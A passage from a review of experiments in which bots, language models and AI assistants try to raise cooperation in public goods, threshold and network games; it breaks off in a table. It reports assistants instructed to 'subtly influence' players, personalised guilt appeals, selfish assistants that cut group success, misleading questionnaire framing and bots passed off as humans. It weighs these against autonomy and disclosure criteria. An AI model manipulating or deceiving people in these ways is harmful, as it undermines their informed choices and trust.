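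Contributions still fell in groups with leaders, but more slowly, at about 0.7 percentage points a round compared with 1.2 in groups without them. This difference was no longer significant when the authors left out one of the studies. Leaders gave 60 percent of their endowment on average, while followers gave 48 percent, so leaders earned less. Eichenseer (2023), in *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments*, found almost the same ratio, with followers giving about 79 percent of what the leader gave, and concluded that few people are willing to accept this disadvantage.

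A bot could bear that cost as long as somebody funds it, but people may follow a human leader because the leader gives something up, or because of who the leader is. Jack and Recalde (2013), in *Local leadership and the voluntary provision of public goods*, asked people in 52 rural Bolivian communities to contribute towards environmental education materials for local schools. Contributions rose when elected local authorities gave first, partly because the authorities gave more when leading than in private and partly because others followed their high contributions. A bot has no office and no money of its own to lose, so results for human leaders probably overstate what an openly artificial leader could achieve.

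### What simulations add

Researchers can test many kinds of bot in computer models, but the results depend heavily on how the simulated people decide. Hintze and Adami (2024), in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, simulated 1,024 players who met in groups of five. Each player had a fixed probability of contributing, and those who earned more left more copies of themselves in the next generation. Over 10,000 generations, the population settled on whichever probability earned the most.

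Agents that always cooperated did not make the simulated players more cooperative. Players still gained from contributing only when the multiplier, *r*, was at least the group size, *n* (here 5), because free-riders share in a generous agent's contribution as much as anyone else. Letting players set the agents' behaviour didn't lower this threshold either, because players had the agents cooperate while withholding their own contributions.

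Agents that copied the player did lower the threshold. Suppose a fraction *m* of the other members does whatever a given player does. When that player puts in one token, the copying agents put in *m*(*n* − 1) more, and the player receives a share of them all. Contributing then pays when

*r* ≥ *n* / (1 + *m*(*n* − 1)).

In a group of five, the required multiplier falls from 5 to 2.5 if one of the other four members is a copying agent, and to 1 if all four are. In the four-player game with a multiplier of 1.5, a player with one copying agent would get back 0.75 tokens for each one contributed, which is still a loss. With two copying agents, the player would get back 1.125 tokens and gain by contributing.

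A group with several humans complicates this, because one agent cannot copy three people at once. In the simulation, the agents copy only the player at the centre of each game, and only that player's earnings count. A bot that copied the average of three humans would add a third of a token for each token that one of them gave, so the return would be 0.5. The matching bot in the experiment by Mutzner and colleagues did something similar with a one-round delay, and contributions in its groups were no higher than in the other groups. To get the full effect, a designer would have to assign agents to individual people, which amounts to a matching grant in which somebody else's money adds to whatever a person gives.

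The always-cooperating agents failed because the model gives its simulated players no wish to match others and no beliefs about them, so a good example cannot influence these players. The result applies to committed free-riders, but it does not show how conditional cooperators would respond. The success of the copying agents also depends on assumptions that may not hold outside the simulation. Contributing can spread through evolution over thousands of generations because it brings higher payoffs, whereas people in a ten-round game would probably need someone to tell them that it does. *Can AI make society less selfish?*, a Michigan State University press release about the work, acknowledges that the findings do not carry over directly to real situations.

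Si, He and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks*, varied how strictly players copy whoever earns most. They used the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and their bots cooperated 90 percent of the time. When players copied others with little regard to earnings, the bots raised cooperation by making it more common and so more likely to be copied. When players copied only those who earned more, the bots made no difference in a population where anyone could meet anyone. On a grid where people met only their neighbours, the bots reduced cooperation in two of the three versions of the model. Cooperators on a grid normally survive by forming clusters. A likely explanation is that a defector does well next to a bot that usually cooperates, and the defector's neighbours then copy the defector.

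More selective agents do better in models where reputations matter. *Artificial Agents Facilitate Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity* (2024) studies indirect reciprocity, in which people help those who have a reputation for helping others. A small fraction of agents that cooperated only with players in good standing raised cooperation in the whole population, and the effect was larger when everyone always regarded the agents as good. Agents that cooperated with everybody did not help. Selective agents give even a selfish player a reason to cooperate, because a player who defects loses future help. Like the copying agents, they work by changing what people stand to gain rather than by setting an example.

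These models include no human participants. Fewer experiments with people have tested reciprocating bots than generous ones, although Shirado and Christakis included tit-for-tat bots as controls in a network experiment.

### Would a language model set a steady example?

The bots described so far follow a line or two of code. A designer might prefer a language model, which can talk and adapt, but its contributions are harder to predict. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had five models of the kind that companies might deploy in large numbers play the collective-risk dilemma, in groups of six copies of the same model. The groups played the standard version, in which a fair share is 20 units, at 11 levels of risk from zero to certainty.

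| Model | Average contribution per player when there was no risk | Groups that reached the target, all risk levels | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | Gives 2 units every round |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | Gives about a fair share and mostly stops once the target is met |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | Gives a fair share at any risk above zero |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | Gives 2 units for nine rounds and usually nothing in the last |
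| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | Keeps paying long after the target is met |

Four of the five models gave much the same amount whatever the risk, even when there was nothing to protect. This consistency could be an advantage in a player meant to set an example. But Grok 4.20's groups kept only a small part of their money, and Qwen3-235B failed when each contribution mattered most. In a mixed group with no margin for error, one unreliable player can make the whole group miss its target. When a single Qwen3-235B player joined five copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, only 11 of 30 groups reached the target, although groups made up entirely of Gemini players always reached it.

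The models also took advantage of generous players. In a group with five copies of Grok 4.20, GPT-5.6 Luna gave only 10.5 units, about half a fair share. When Huynh and colleagues told the models that only their own final payoff counted, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave almost nothing at zero risk, and Qwen3-235B's contributions fell from about 18 units to 8 at both low and high risk. The same model could therefore set a good or a bad example depending on an instruction that the other players never see.

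Results for earlier models were just as uneven. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven agents play a 15-round public goods game in which they could choose to join an institution that allowed rewards and punishments. Llama-3.3-70B gave 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, and GPT-4o gave 13.7. The o1-mini model, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, gave 5.4, and in 69 percent of cases it gave a quarter of its endowment or less. Reasoning did not always have this effect, since o3-mini, also a reasoning model, never gave so little at its medium setting. All these models are now old, so the study is mainly useful as a warning that a newer model may set a worse example than the one it replaces.

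Small changes in wording can also affect how much a language model cooperates. Bin Tareaf (2026) tested twelve open-weight models in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* and found that reversing the order of two listed actions cut one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Designers who want steady contributions can have a fixed rule set the amount and use the language model only for conversation.

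Talking with an artificial player may raise cooperation more than its good example does. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2. The model opened by cooperating and rarely defected first, yet people who could not talk to it cooperated only 49 percent of the time. A free-form chat before the first round raised this to 84 percent.

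In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a language model in place of human followers. Each group of ten included up to two bots that always gave everything, and the language model played the other members. Without bots, the share of wealth that players contributed fell by about 3 percentage points a round. One bot almost stopped the decline, and two turned it into a slight rise. But with bots present, the players gave less relative to what they expected from others. The bots' effect also disappeared when each player moved to a single round with strangers.

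This result is more favourable than the one Mutzner and colleagues obtained with people, even though each bot made up a smaller part of the group. However, it may not predict how humans would behave. In Bin Tareaf's tests, eight of eleven models made first-round contributions similar to those of humans, but none matched human contributions by the end of the game, when an example-setter's effect matters most.

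### Bots passed off as people

The experiments with planted players do badly on disclosure, one of the four autonomy criteria, because they withheld information and some also told participants things that were false. Mutzner and colleagues told about half of their participants that the bot was human. Suri and Watts told players that they would join "23 other Turkers", workers on the Amazon platform used for recruitment, when a computer held four of the places. Groups told that one member was an AI were better informed, but they still did not know its strategy or why it was there.

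Suri and Watts discussed this deception, noting that experimental economists reject deception on principle, while psychologists accept it if the benefits outweigh the harm. They considered the harm minimal and the gain in causal knowledge worth it. They also suggested that the instructions could have mentioned that automated agents might sometimes play certain positions. They did not believe this would have changed the results, but they did not test it. Such a notice would have corrected the false statement, but players still could not have known which neighbour was artificial or that its purpose was to change what they gave.

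The financial harm was indeed small. A planted cooperator who gave 10 points added 4 to each neighbour's earnings, more than a typical neighbour lost by giving more in response. A stronger objection is that people falsely believed they had a generous neighbour. Deception can also do damage beyond the game. In the experiment by Mutzner and colleagues, 19 percent of participants said they had doubted the description of their group. If hidden bots became common, people would have reason to doubt real generosity too, and conditional cooperators depend on recognising it.

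Players could only partly refuse. They could give whatever they liked, including nothing, but they could not choose a group without a bot. In the game run by Mutzner and colleagues, anyone who left ended the game for the whole group, and the remaining members received only the fixed fee. Participants in both experiments agreed to take part in a study, and reviewers approved the procedures, but no group chose to have an artificial member.

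On this evidence, an undisclosed generous bot is hard to justify outside the laboratory. Where players saw only totals, it had little effect whether they were told it was a human or a program, so a designer had nothing to gain by calling it human. Where players saw individual contributions, it did raise giving, but nobody knows how much of that effect would have remained if they had known it was a program. In an open version, players would be told that a program gives first, how much it gives and who pays for it, and they would vote on whether to have it. A bot that matched each person's contribution would fit the criteria even better, because players can calculate the incentive for themselves and the bot would be much less effective if they did not know about it.

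## Does information, advice or persuasion from an artificial assistant help?

An assistant that does not play in the game can influence people only through what it tells them. It can supply facts about the game or the group, recommend a contribution, or try to persuade, and a language model can fit its arguments to the listener. Suppose five players need to give 30 tokens between them and gave 28 in the last round. The assistant could report that they were two tokens short, or recommend that everyone give 6. To persuade, it might tell a public-spirited player that the others are counting on them, and a more self-interested player that giving more will protect their own money. In practice these approaches overlap, since a well-timed fact can also persuade.

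Persuasion has the clearest effect on cooperation of the three, but it has done more to reduce cooperation than to raise it.

### Reminding people how the game works

Renoux, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Agent-Based Feedback on Prosociality in Social Dilemmas*, tested factual reminders in a game about a spreading pest. Five farmers each receive 5 coins a year for 15 years and decide how much to pay into a joint fund. If the fund collects *c* coins in a year, the chance of holding back the pest that year is

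0.2*c* / (1 + 0.2*c*).

If all five farmers pay 3 coins each, the chance of stopping the pest is 75%. If one of them pays nothing, it drops only to 71%, so a free-rider saves 3 coins at little added risk, especially on a farm far from the pest. A farmer whose land the pest reaches loses all their savings.

After six of the years, an on-screen character called Pat the Bot displayed a sentence. One group read explanations of the problem, such as that the pest was less likely to spread the more the farmers paid. A second group read about strategies and their consequences, such as that the risk would fall to 25% if everyone paid 3 coins. A third group read a mixture, and a control group never saw Pat. Renoux and colleagues expected all three versions to raise contributions and the mixture to work best, because earlier research had found that both kinds of message helped when people exchanged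 them in conversation.

Only the explanations of the problem seemed to help. In the years just after a message, people who read explanations paid 3.62 coins on average, compared with 3.22 in the control group, 3.13 among those who read about strategies and 3.37 among those who read the mixture. Savings at the end of the game did not differ significantly between the groups. Renoux and colleagues concluded that explaining the problem helped only briefly.

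The evidence for a benefit is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.003 suggests, because the test appears to have counted decisions instead of people. The test statistic was 61,072.5, but comparing 76 people with 51 could give at most 3,876. The evidence that the benefit was brief is also weak. People who read explanations of the problem finished with 5.2 fewer coins than the control group. That averages 0.35 coins a year over the whole game, almost as large as the gap of 0.40 just after a message. The margin of error on the total difference is about 6 coins, so there could be a small lasting effect or none.

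The researchers also excluded 75 people who failed questions about the rules and five who failed attention checks. People who misunderstood the rules were the ones reminders could have helped most. If the software assigned participants evenly, with about 86 in each condition, then roughly 70 of the 80 exclusions came from the two conditions without explanations of the problem. The explanations may therefore have taught people the rules, and the exclusions may have left a control group that understood the game unusually well. Confusion can raise contributions as well as lower them, so it is hard to tell which way the exclusions biased the comparison.

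One reason Pat's facts might not have raised contributions is that players had already learned them in the tutorial. Players may also have seen Pat as an expert, and Renoux and colleagues cite earlier work in which explanations of the problem helped when they came from peers but not when they came from an expert. Facts about strategy may also draw attention to the private cost of giving. People who read that their contribution affected both their bonus and the pest gave less than people who did not. However, that was one of twelve sentences the researchers tested, and a sentence with nearly the same meaning had no significant effect.

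Pat also gave participants some false information. It told them that a player's contribution directly affected the risk, but the pest followed a script regardless of what anyone paid. The other four farmers were programs, although participants had been led to believe they were people. The researchers revealed the deception afterwards.

### Recommending a contribution

In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) tested a fixed recommendation as part of a larger experiment. In each of five rounds, players received 10 tokens each and chose how many to give towards preventing a flood. A full group of five had to give 30 tokens, or 6 per player, and the target fell in proportion if someone dropped out. Players kept that round's remaining tokens if the group reached the target, but had an 80% chance of losing them if it fell short. Each token they kept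 was worth 5 cents.

In the recommendation condition, players pledged an amount, read a short message in favour of high contributions, and then confirmed or changed their pledge. One message recommended that many players give more than their fair share to make up for those who gave little. Groups met the target in an average of 3.76 of five rounds, compared with 3.75 in a control condition without messages.

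The messages asked for something players had little reason to do, so this does not show that recommendations are useless. None of the messages stated the number 6, which is a player's fair share. If the other four players give 24 tokens, a player who gives 6 keeps 4 for certain, while a player who gives nothing has a one in five chance of keeping 10, which is worth 2 on average. So if players expect the others to follow a recommendation of 6, it is in their own interest to follow it too. This is not true of a recommendation to give more than a fair share, because a player who expects the others to follow it can give less.

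Møller and colleagues cite three other studies in support of the view that AI has limited or no effect on cooperation in group games. In *Norms in Conflict* (2026), Qiao, Tabarrok, Zubrickas and Cason examine why AI advisers fail to improve coordination. Møller and colleagues describe the study as an attempt to supply information that players lacked. Brito and colleagues (2025) reported a worse outcome in their title, *Assistant Robots with an Agenda foster Uncooperative Behaviors*. Shen and colleagues (2025) studied unequal access to help in *The Impact of Asymmetric AI Assistance on Decision-Making in Social Dilemmas*. The assistants had different jobs, so they may have failed for different reasons.

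One possible reason is that people disagree about what is fair. Romero and Zhang ran an experiment without AI in which the outcome with equal payoffs was not the most efficient one. Players coordinated in less than half of cases, mostly on equal payoffs or a compromise and very rarely on the efficient outcome. An adviser can calculate which option produces the most money, but that will not persuade people who object to the division. Such a dispute may need something closer to mediation, which researchers have tried with AI in political deliberation.

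Another possible reason is that an assistant may serve one player at the group's expense. In the flood game, a player who cares only about money should give 4 tokens if the other four give 26 in total, and nothing if they give 30. The player should also give nothing if the others give 21, because making up the missing 9 would leave only 1 token, less than the 2 they can expect to keep by giving nothing. An honest personal adviser would therefore recommend a contribution only when it was likely to decide the outcome. If only one player has such an adviser, that player can free-ride more skilfully. If all five have one, the right advice for each depends on what the other advisers recommend.

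Comparing different kinds of advice directly may give a clearer answer. One registered trial, *The effects of different types and sources of advice on promoting cooperation*, has people play a public goods game after receiving advice, including a recommended contribution, from earlier players or from ChatGPT. In another, *AI Assistance, Social Preferences, and Beliefs in Economic Games*, everyone plays the same games twice, but only some have an AI assistant the second time.

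### Persuasion fitted to the listener

The main experiment by Møller and colleagues had 1,283 participants in 307 games. Besides the control and the fixed message, it had four conditions in which players pledged an amount, chatted with a language model for at least 30 seconds, and then made a final decision. Everyone in a group had the same type of assistant. The assistant was instructed to get players to give more in two conditions and less in the other two. In one condition of each pair, it also received the player's social value orientation, a measure of how a person weighs their own payoff against other people's.

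To measure this, the researchers had asked participants to make nine choices about dividing money with a stranger. In one, they could choose $480 for each person; $540 for themselves and $280 for the other; or $480 for themselves and $80 for the other. Participants were classified as cooperative if they chose the first kind of option at least six times, individualistic if they chose the second kind that often, and competitive if they chose the third. Nobody was classified as competitive.

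The personalised assistants were instructed to match their arguments to these types. The personalised cooperative assistant was told to appeal to a cooperative player's sense of duty and leadership, and to use some guilt about letting the team down. With an individualistic player, it was told to avoid mentioning the group and to present contributions as insurance for the player's own money. The personalised selfish assistant was told to warn cooperative players that others were exploiting them, and to tell individualistic players that every token they gave was money lost.

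| Condition | Games | Average contribution, out of 10 tokens | Targets met per game, out of 5 | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | 6.30 | 3.75 | $0.68 |
| Fixed message | 51 | 6.35 | 3.76 | $0.70 |
| Cooperative assistant | 50 | 6.62 | 4.29 | $0.72 |
| Cooperative assistant, personalised | 52 | 6.57 | 4.20 | $0.71 |
| Selfish assistant | 50 | 5.62 | 2.54 | $0.54 |
| Selfish assistant, personalised | 52 | 5.41 | 2.04 | $0.49 |

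Personalising the cooperative assistant made it more effective in the first round, but over the whole game it did no better than the ordinary version. Individualistic players with the personalised version gave significantly more than individualistic players in the control condition. Cooperative players changed their usual behaviour only when they had a selfish assistant. Personalisation made the selfish assistant more damaging, reducing the number of targets met from 2.54 to 2.04.

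The evidence that the selfish assistants did harm is stronger than the evidence that the cooperative ones helped. The ordinary cooperative assistant added 0.54 targets per game. By a rough calculation, that is about three times its standard error if a group's five results were independent, but only 1.4 times if each group either always succeeded or always failed. The true ratio is probably in between. The loss of 1.71 targets with the personalised selfish assistant would be nearly four times its standard error even under the second assumption.

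Dropouts also complicate comparisons with the control. The analysis included an average of 4.6 players per game in the control but 3.8 with the personalised cooperative assistant, perhaps because some people tired of chatting every round. If the least engaged players tended to give the least, their absence would make the assistant look more effective than it was. This bias is less of a concern when comparing cooperative and selfish assistants, because those groups were of similar size.

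### How a third of a token changes success

The ordinary cooperative assistant raised contributions by only 0.32 tokens per player, but missed targets fell from 1.25 to 0.71 per game. A small increase can matter this much when it brings a group up to its target of 30 tokens. If four players give 6 tokens each and the fifth gives 5, the group is one token short. The players have 21 tokens left but an 80% chance of losing them all, so on average they can expect to keep 4.2. If the fifth player gives one more token, they keep 20 for certain. That token raises the amount they can expect to keep by almost 16 tokens, but a 31st would bring no further benefit.

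At the control average of 6.30, a full group gives 31.5 tokens, just above the target. The ordinary cooperative assistant raised this to 33.1, and the personalised selfish assistant lowered it to about 27. When many groups finish close to the target, small changes like these determine whether a large share of them reach it.

The threshold magnified rises and falls in contributions about equally. In all four conditions with an assistant, each change of 0.1 tokens per player went with a change of 0.17 to 0.19 in the number of targets met. The selfish assistants lowered the number of targets met by more than the cooperative ones raised it because they changed contributions more.

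Success improved more than earnings did. Players with a cooperative assistant earned only 3 or 4 cents more than the control group, partly because groups gained nothing from tokens they gave beyond the 30 needed. If everyone had given exactly 6 in every round, each player would have earned a dollar. The selfish assistants had instructions to maximise players' personal earnings, but they cut average earnings by 14 and 19 cents. Advice to save a token may have helped a single player whose group would reach the target anyway, but here all five players received it.

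### Why the gain faded and the damage lasted

The difference between the cooperative assistants and the control faded after the opening rounds, although players chatted with the assistant throughout. The effect probably did not vanish, because an assistant that helped only in the first round would have had to raise the success rate in that round by 54 percentage points to produce the gain of 0.54 targets per game. A smaller benefit may have continued but been too slight to detect in any single round.

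Møller and colleagues suggest that repeating the intervention every round may have tired participants. Players also argued back more when the assistant suggested higher contributions. Another likely reason is that, after the first round, players could see what their group had actually given. A group that has given 33 tokens doesn't need to give more, and each player can save money by giving slightly less. After a suggestion to cut their contribution, one participant reasoned that the group had reached 31 when they gave 8, so 7 might still be enough. Control groups also did fairly well on their own, which left limited room for improvement.

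Once a group fell below the target, recovering was much harder. Suppose a selfish assistant persuades all five players to give 5 tokens. The group has 25 and will probably lose its savings. A player who returns to 6 in the next round raises the total only to 26, and to reach 30 alone would have to give all 10 of their tokens. Each player does best to give nothing unless several raise their contributions together, which was hard to arrange because the players could not talk to one another.

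A failed round could also make the assistant's warnings look true. The personalised selfish assistant had instructions to tell cooperative players that others would take advantage of them, though neither the assistant nor the players could see what any other individual gave. If all five players gave less as a result, each would see a low total and might take it as proof that the others were free-riding. Conditional cooperators would then reduce their contributions again. The cooperative assistants had no similar cycle to help them, because when a group succeeds with tokens to spare, its members have a reason to give less.

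The cooperative assistants typically suggested giving 1 token more, while the selfish ones suggested giving 2 or 3 tokens less. Because the suggestions differed in size, the experiment does not show that people are more easily persuaded to be selfish than to be generous. Over the whole game, contributions changed by roughly 0.3 tokens for each token of suggested change, in both directions. The selfish assistants' larger suggestions may also help explain why the damage lasted, since a big early drop is more likely to take a group below the target. To separate the effect of direction from that of size, researchers would need to have both types suggest changes of the same size.

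Changing the instructions was enough to turn one type of assistant into the other. A water authority that gave farmers a persuasive assistant would therefore need to control who could edit its instructions, and to let farmers see them.

### Did the assistants respect players' autonomy?

The cooperative assistants do poorly on disclosure. Players probably knew they were talking to an AI, because the exit survey asked how the AI had influenced them, but they were not told its aim in any condition. The AI was instructed to "subtly influence" them to give more in the current round and later ones.

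In the personalised conditions, the instructions also misled players by stating that the questionnaire was not part of the main experiment and would not affect their earnings. The researchers then used the answers to choose arguments meant to change players' contributions, on which their earnings depended. This was more misleading than leaving the purpose of the questions unexplained.

Players made the final decision and could keep their original pledge whatever the assistant suggested. They had to talk with it for at least 30 seconds each round, and they could not choose an assistant that did not know their type.

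Whether the assistant gave relevant reasons depended on the situation. The argument that a contribution works as insurance is sound for an individualistic player whose group is a few tokens short. It is false once the group has enough, but the assistant's instructions to push for more set no upper limit. Appealing to guilt is also hard to defend when the player has already pledged a fair share, because the guilt would be undeserved and the appeal therefore manipulative on Noggle's account.

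Fitting an explanation to the listener is not manipulative in itself. A doctor may discuss the same operation differently with an athlete and a pianist. One test for manipulation is whether the assistant could show each player what it had told the others. The insurance argument might pass this test, because it is true for anyone whose group is at risk of falling short. It would be more awkward if players discovered that the assistant had praised one of them as the group's moral anchor while deliberately avoiding mentioning the group to another.

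In *Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change* (2026), participants perceived a stronger social norm of donating and were more willing to donate after discussing charitable donations with several artificial agents, particularly if the agents belonged to their own group. What other people do can be a relevant reason to give, but agreement among programs is not evidence of what people do. An assistant that creates the impression of a norm in this way therefore fails the criterion, even if the donations go to a good cause.

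Participants in the flood game signed a consent form for the study, but they did not vote on whether to have an assistant or what it should try to achieve. A vote might not favour the kind of agent that helps a group most. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three. They preferred an AI adviser, but groups gained most when they could use AI delegates.

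### An open alternative

An assistant for the flood game could do much better on all four criteria. After a round in which the group gave 28 tokens, it would tell the players that its purpose is to help them reach the target at the lowest cost. It would explain that they were 2 tokens short, that 6 tokens each would be enough, and that a player who gives 6 when the others give 24 can expect to keep twice as much as one who gives nothing. It would give everyone the same figures, offer to stay silent, and operate only if the group had voted for it. Møller and colleagues had already given their assistants the target, the fair share and the risk of a flood, so they would have needed to change only the instructions and the voting procedure.

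This assistant would sometimes have to recommend giving less. If a group gave 33 tokens, it would point out that 3 were wasted, whereas the cooperative assistants were instructed to keep asking for more. Groups using it might therefore contribute less but earn more.

Neither Møller and colleagues nor Renoux and colleagues compared an open assistant with a subtle one. Pat the Bot supplied the arithmetic openly but did not state an aim, and it appeared in a game where one player's contribution made little difference to the risk. Openness may not make an assistant much less influential, since Akbulut and colleagues found no consistent link between a language model's use of manipulative tactics and its influence. However, the model's goal was hidden even when it was not told to use such tactics, so their result does not show what happens when people know the goal. Talking with an openly artificial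 partner raised cooperation in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, but that partner was also a player and could keep its promises.

A fair test would keep conversation length and the size of the suggested change constant, and separately vary whether the assistant states its aim and whether it relies on arithmetic or emotional appeals. Researchers could also ask each group at the end whether it wants to keep the assistant for another game.

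An assistant that honestly calculates players' payoffs is likely to work best in threshold games, where contributing can be in a player's own interest. In the standard public goods game, it would have to tell players that they lose money on every token they give. It could add that everyone does better if all contribute, but that would not persuade a committed free-rider.

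## Can an agent raise cooperation by suggesting whom people interact with?

A free-rider who isn't persuaded by arguments may still care about losing partners. In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers fixed who played with whom, so a cooperator could stop supporting a free-rider only by giving less to everyone. In other experiments, players could make and break links between rounds, and a program suggested which links to change.

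### The network game

In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) put groups of 16 people into random networks where each person had an average of 4.4 human neighbours. In each of 30 rounds, players either cooperated with all their neighbours, paying 5 cents per neighbour to give each one 10 cents, or defected against all of them, paying nothing. A player with five cooperating neighbours therefore earned 25 cents by cooperating and 50 cents by defecting. Bonuses averaged $9.50, compared with less than a dollar in the flood game.

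The value of a link depends on whether the two people it connects cooperate. Two cooperators each gain 5 cents a round from their link, and two defectors gain nothing. If a cooperator is linked to a defector, the cooperator loses 5 cents and the defector gains 10. Cutting that link saves the cooperator money and ends the defector's income from it, without affecting anyone else's payoff. This isn't possible with real public goods such as a stable climate, because nobody can withhold them from a single free-rider.

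The threat of losing links can make cooperation profitable even for a selfish player. A player with five neighbours saves 25 cents by defecting for one round. But if one neighbour who would have kept cooperating leaves as a result, the player earns 5 cents less in each round after going back to cooperating. That loss cancels the gain after five rounds, or after one round if all five neighbours leave.

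After each round, the computer picked 5% of the 120 pairs of people, or about 6. One person in each chosen pair could cut their link if they had one, or create one without the other's consent if they didn't. The person deciding could see whether the other had just cooperated.

### Offers to make or cut links

Shirado and Christakis added 16 bots to most of the groups and gave each bot a lasting link to one person. Players did not know the bots were there. In three conditions, each bot always cooperated and gave its neighbour an extra chance each round to change a link with another person. The neighbour could decline. These three conditions differed only in which links the bots picked.

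| What the bots offered (8 groups each) | Cooperation in the first round | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| A change to a link picked at random | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| A new link to a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| A chance to cut a link to a defector | 60.4% | 79.4% |

In two other conditions, the bots did not suggest changes to whom people interacted with. The bots always cooperated in one condition and played tit-for-tat in the other, cooperating at first and then copying the neighbour's previous choice. Cooperation declined in both conditions, much as it did without bots.

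A mathematical model suggests that the tit-for-tat bots may have been too few. Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, studied fixed networks where everyone has *k* neighbours, cooperating costs *c* and the recipient gains *b*. They found that bots of this kind tip the long-run balance towards cooperation only when their share of the population exceeds

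((*c*/*b*)*k* − 1) / (*k* − 1).

With *c* at half of *b* and five neighbours each, the minimum share is 37.5%. In the tit-for-tat groups, bots made up about 18% of the average player's neighbours. In the model, adding bots beyond an optimal level breaks up clusters of cooperators and reduces cooperation. The model's simulated players copy neighbours who earn more, so its figures are only a rough guide to what people would do.

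Much of the improvement in the network experiment came from having more chances to change links. The bots raised the share of pairs that could change their link from 5% to 16%. Cooperation ended 32 percentage points higher in groups with random offers than in groups without bots, and 43 points higher in groups with offers to cut links to defectors. This fits the earlier finding in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) that cooperation stays high without any artificial agent when people can change their links often, because they drop defectors and seek out cooperators.

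Targeting defectors added another 11 points, but this figure is uncertain. Judging by how much groups varied in the first round, the margin of error on a difference between two sets of eight groups is about 14 points. Shirado and Christakis report a highly significant difference in the trends. However, their statistical model let groups differ in their level of cooperation but not in their trend, which can make differences between trends look more certain than they are. The groups with offers to cut links also happened to start below the 68.2% average across conditions, so some of their rise may have been a return to normal. Measured from that average, the rise would be 11 points instead of 19.

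Introductions to cooperators were no worse than having no bots, although they look very bad in the table. A typical player's odds of cooperating fell by about 12% a round with introductions and 13% without bots. But introductions didn't bring the benefit that the same number of random offers did.

Shirado and Christakis explain this by how players responded to their neighbours. People were more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours did, and less likely when they had more neighbours overall. Losing a defecting neighbour leaves a player with fewer neighbours and a higher proportion of cooperators, and both changes encourage cooperation. Gaining a cooperating neighbour adds a cooperator but also increases the number of neighbours, and these effects almost cancel out. Introducing a defector to a cooperator therefore did little to make the defector cooperate, and it made the cooperator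 more likely to stop cooperating.

The damage may also have depended on cooperators being unable to refuse new links. Zhu (2026), in *Decision time is associated with future cooperation and social rewiring decisions*, reanalysed a similar game in which both people had to agree to a new link. Cooperators accepted about 90% of links to other cooperators but less than a quarter of links to defectors. If cooperators could refuse, introductions would probably do less harm, but many would never take place.

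Only the offers to cut links to defectors helped cooperators to cluster. In those groups, cooperators gradually came to earn more than defectors. But a higher rate of cooperation doesn't always mean higher earnings for the group, because the amount people give depends on how many neighbours they have. Sixteen players create $1.28 a round between them if 80% cooperate and each has two human neighbours, but $2.40 if 60% cooperate and each has five. The cuts thinned out the network at first, but by the last round it was about as dense as in groups without bots.

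### A single bot, and bots that players could see

In a second experiment, Shirado and Christakis added only one bot, with five links, to each of eight groups. If one of its neighbours had defected, the bot dropped that neighbour and linked to a cooperator instead. If a neighbour had cooperated but was linked to a defector, the bot offered to cut that link. If a neighbour had cooperated and was linked only to cooperators, the bot offered a link to another cooperator.

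Cooperation improved significantly compared with groups without bots. Eventually more than half of the bot's interventions were introductions, although introductions had failed when 16 bots offered them to everyone from the start. Introducing cooperators to each other once they have no defecting neighbours avoids the harm caused by connecting them to defectors.

This experiment had no version in which a single bot made random offers, so it does not show how much the bot's strategy mattered. The cooperation rate may also slightly overstate the bot's effect, because players with no neighbours did not get to choose, and completely isolated defectors were therefore no longer counted. This should not have affected the groups with 16 bots, where everyone kept a bot as a neighbour. *Bot Cooperation Experiment Dataset* (Shirado, 2020) provides the raw records of every session, so other researchers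 could count how many people ended up isolated.

Shirado and Christakis also repeated the first experiment's most successful condition, this time telling players which neighbours were bots and which offers came from them. The bots' offers to cut links to defectors still raised cooperation. Knowing about the bots may have made little difference because they mainly pointed to another person's behaviour, which players could see for themselves. Each version had eight groups, so the experiment could have missed a moderate weakening of the effect.

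### A planner trained on simulated people

Shirado and Christakis wrote their bots' strategies by hand. McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, instead trained a program to find a strategy. They kept the groups of 16 and the payoffs of 5 and 10 cents but shortened the game to 15 rounds. Their program acted as a social planner and did not play the game. It saw the whole network and every player's latest choice, and recommended which links to make or cut. Players could accept or reject each recommendation.

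Training a planner on real people would have taken far too long, so McKee and colleagues built simulated players to train it on. A simulated player's chance of cooperating depended on how many neighbours it had, the number and proportion of them that cooperated, and its own fixed disposition. Its chance of accepting a recommendation depended on whether the planner recommended making or breaking a link and on whether the other player had just cooperated. The researchers set these probabilities to match the behaviour of real participants in other conditions of the experiment.

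The planner learned by trial and error, starting with random recommendations and shifting towards those that earned a higher reward. The reward combined the players' wealth with a measure of recommendation quality. McKee and colleagues trained 30 copies for up to 50 million simulated rounds each, then tested one of the best with people. This planner could only recommend links, but similar software can also divide a shared resource, as in the simulations of *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026).

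| Recommendations | Groups | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| None, with fixed links | 11 | 42.8% |
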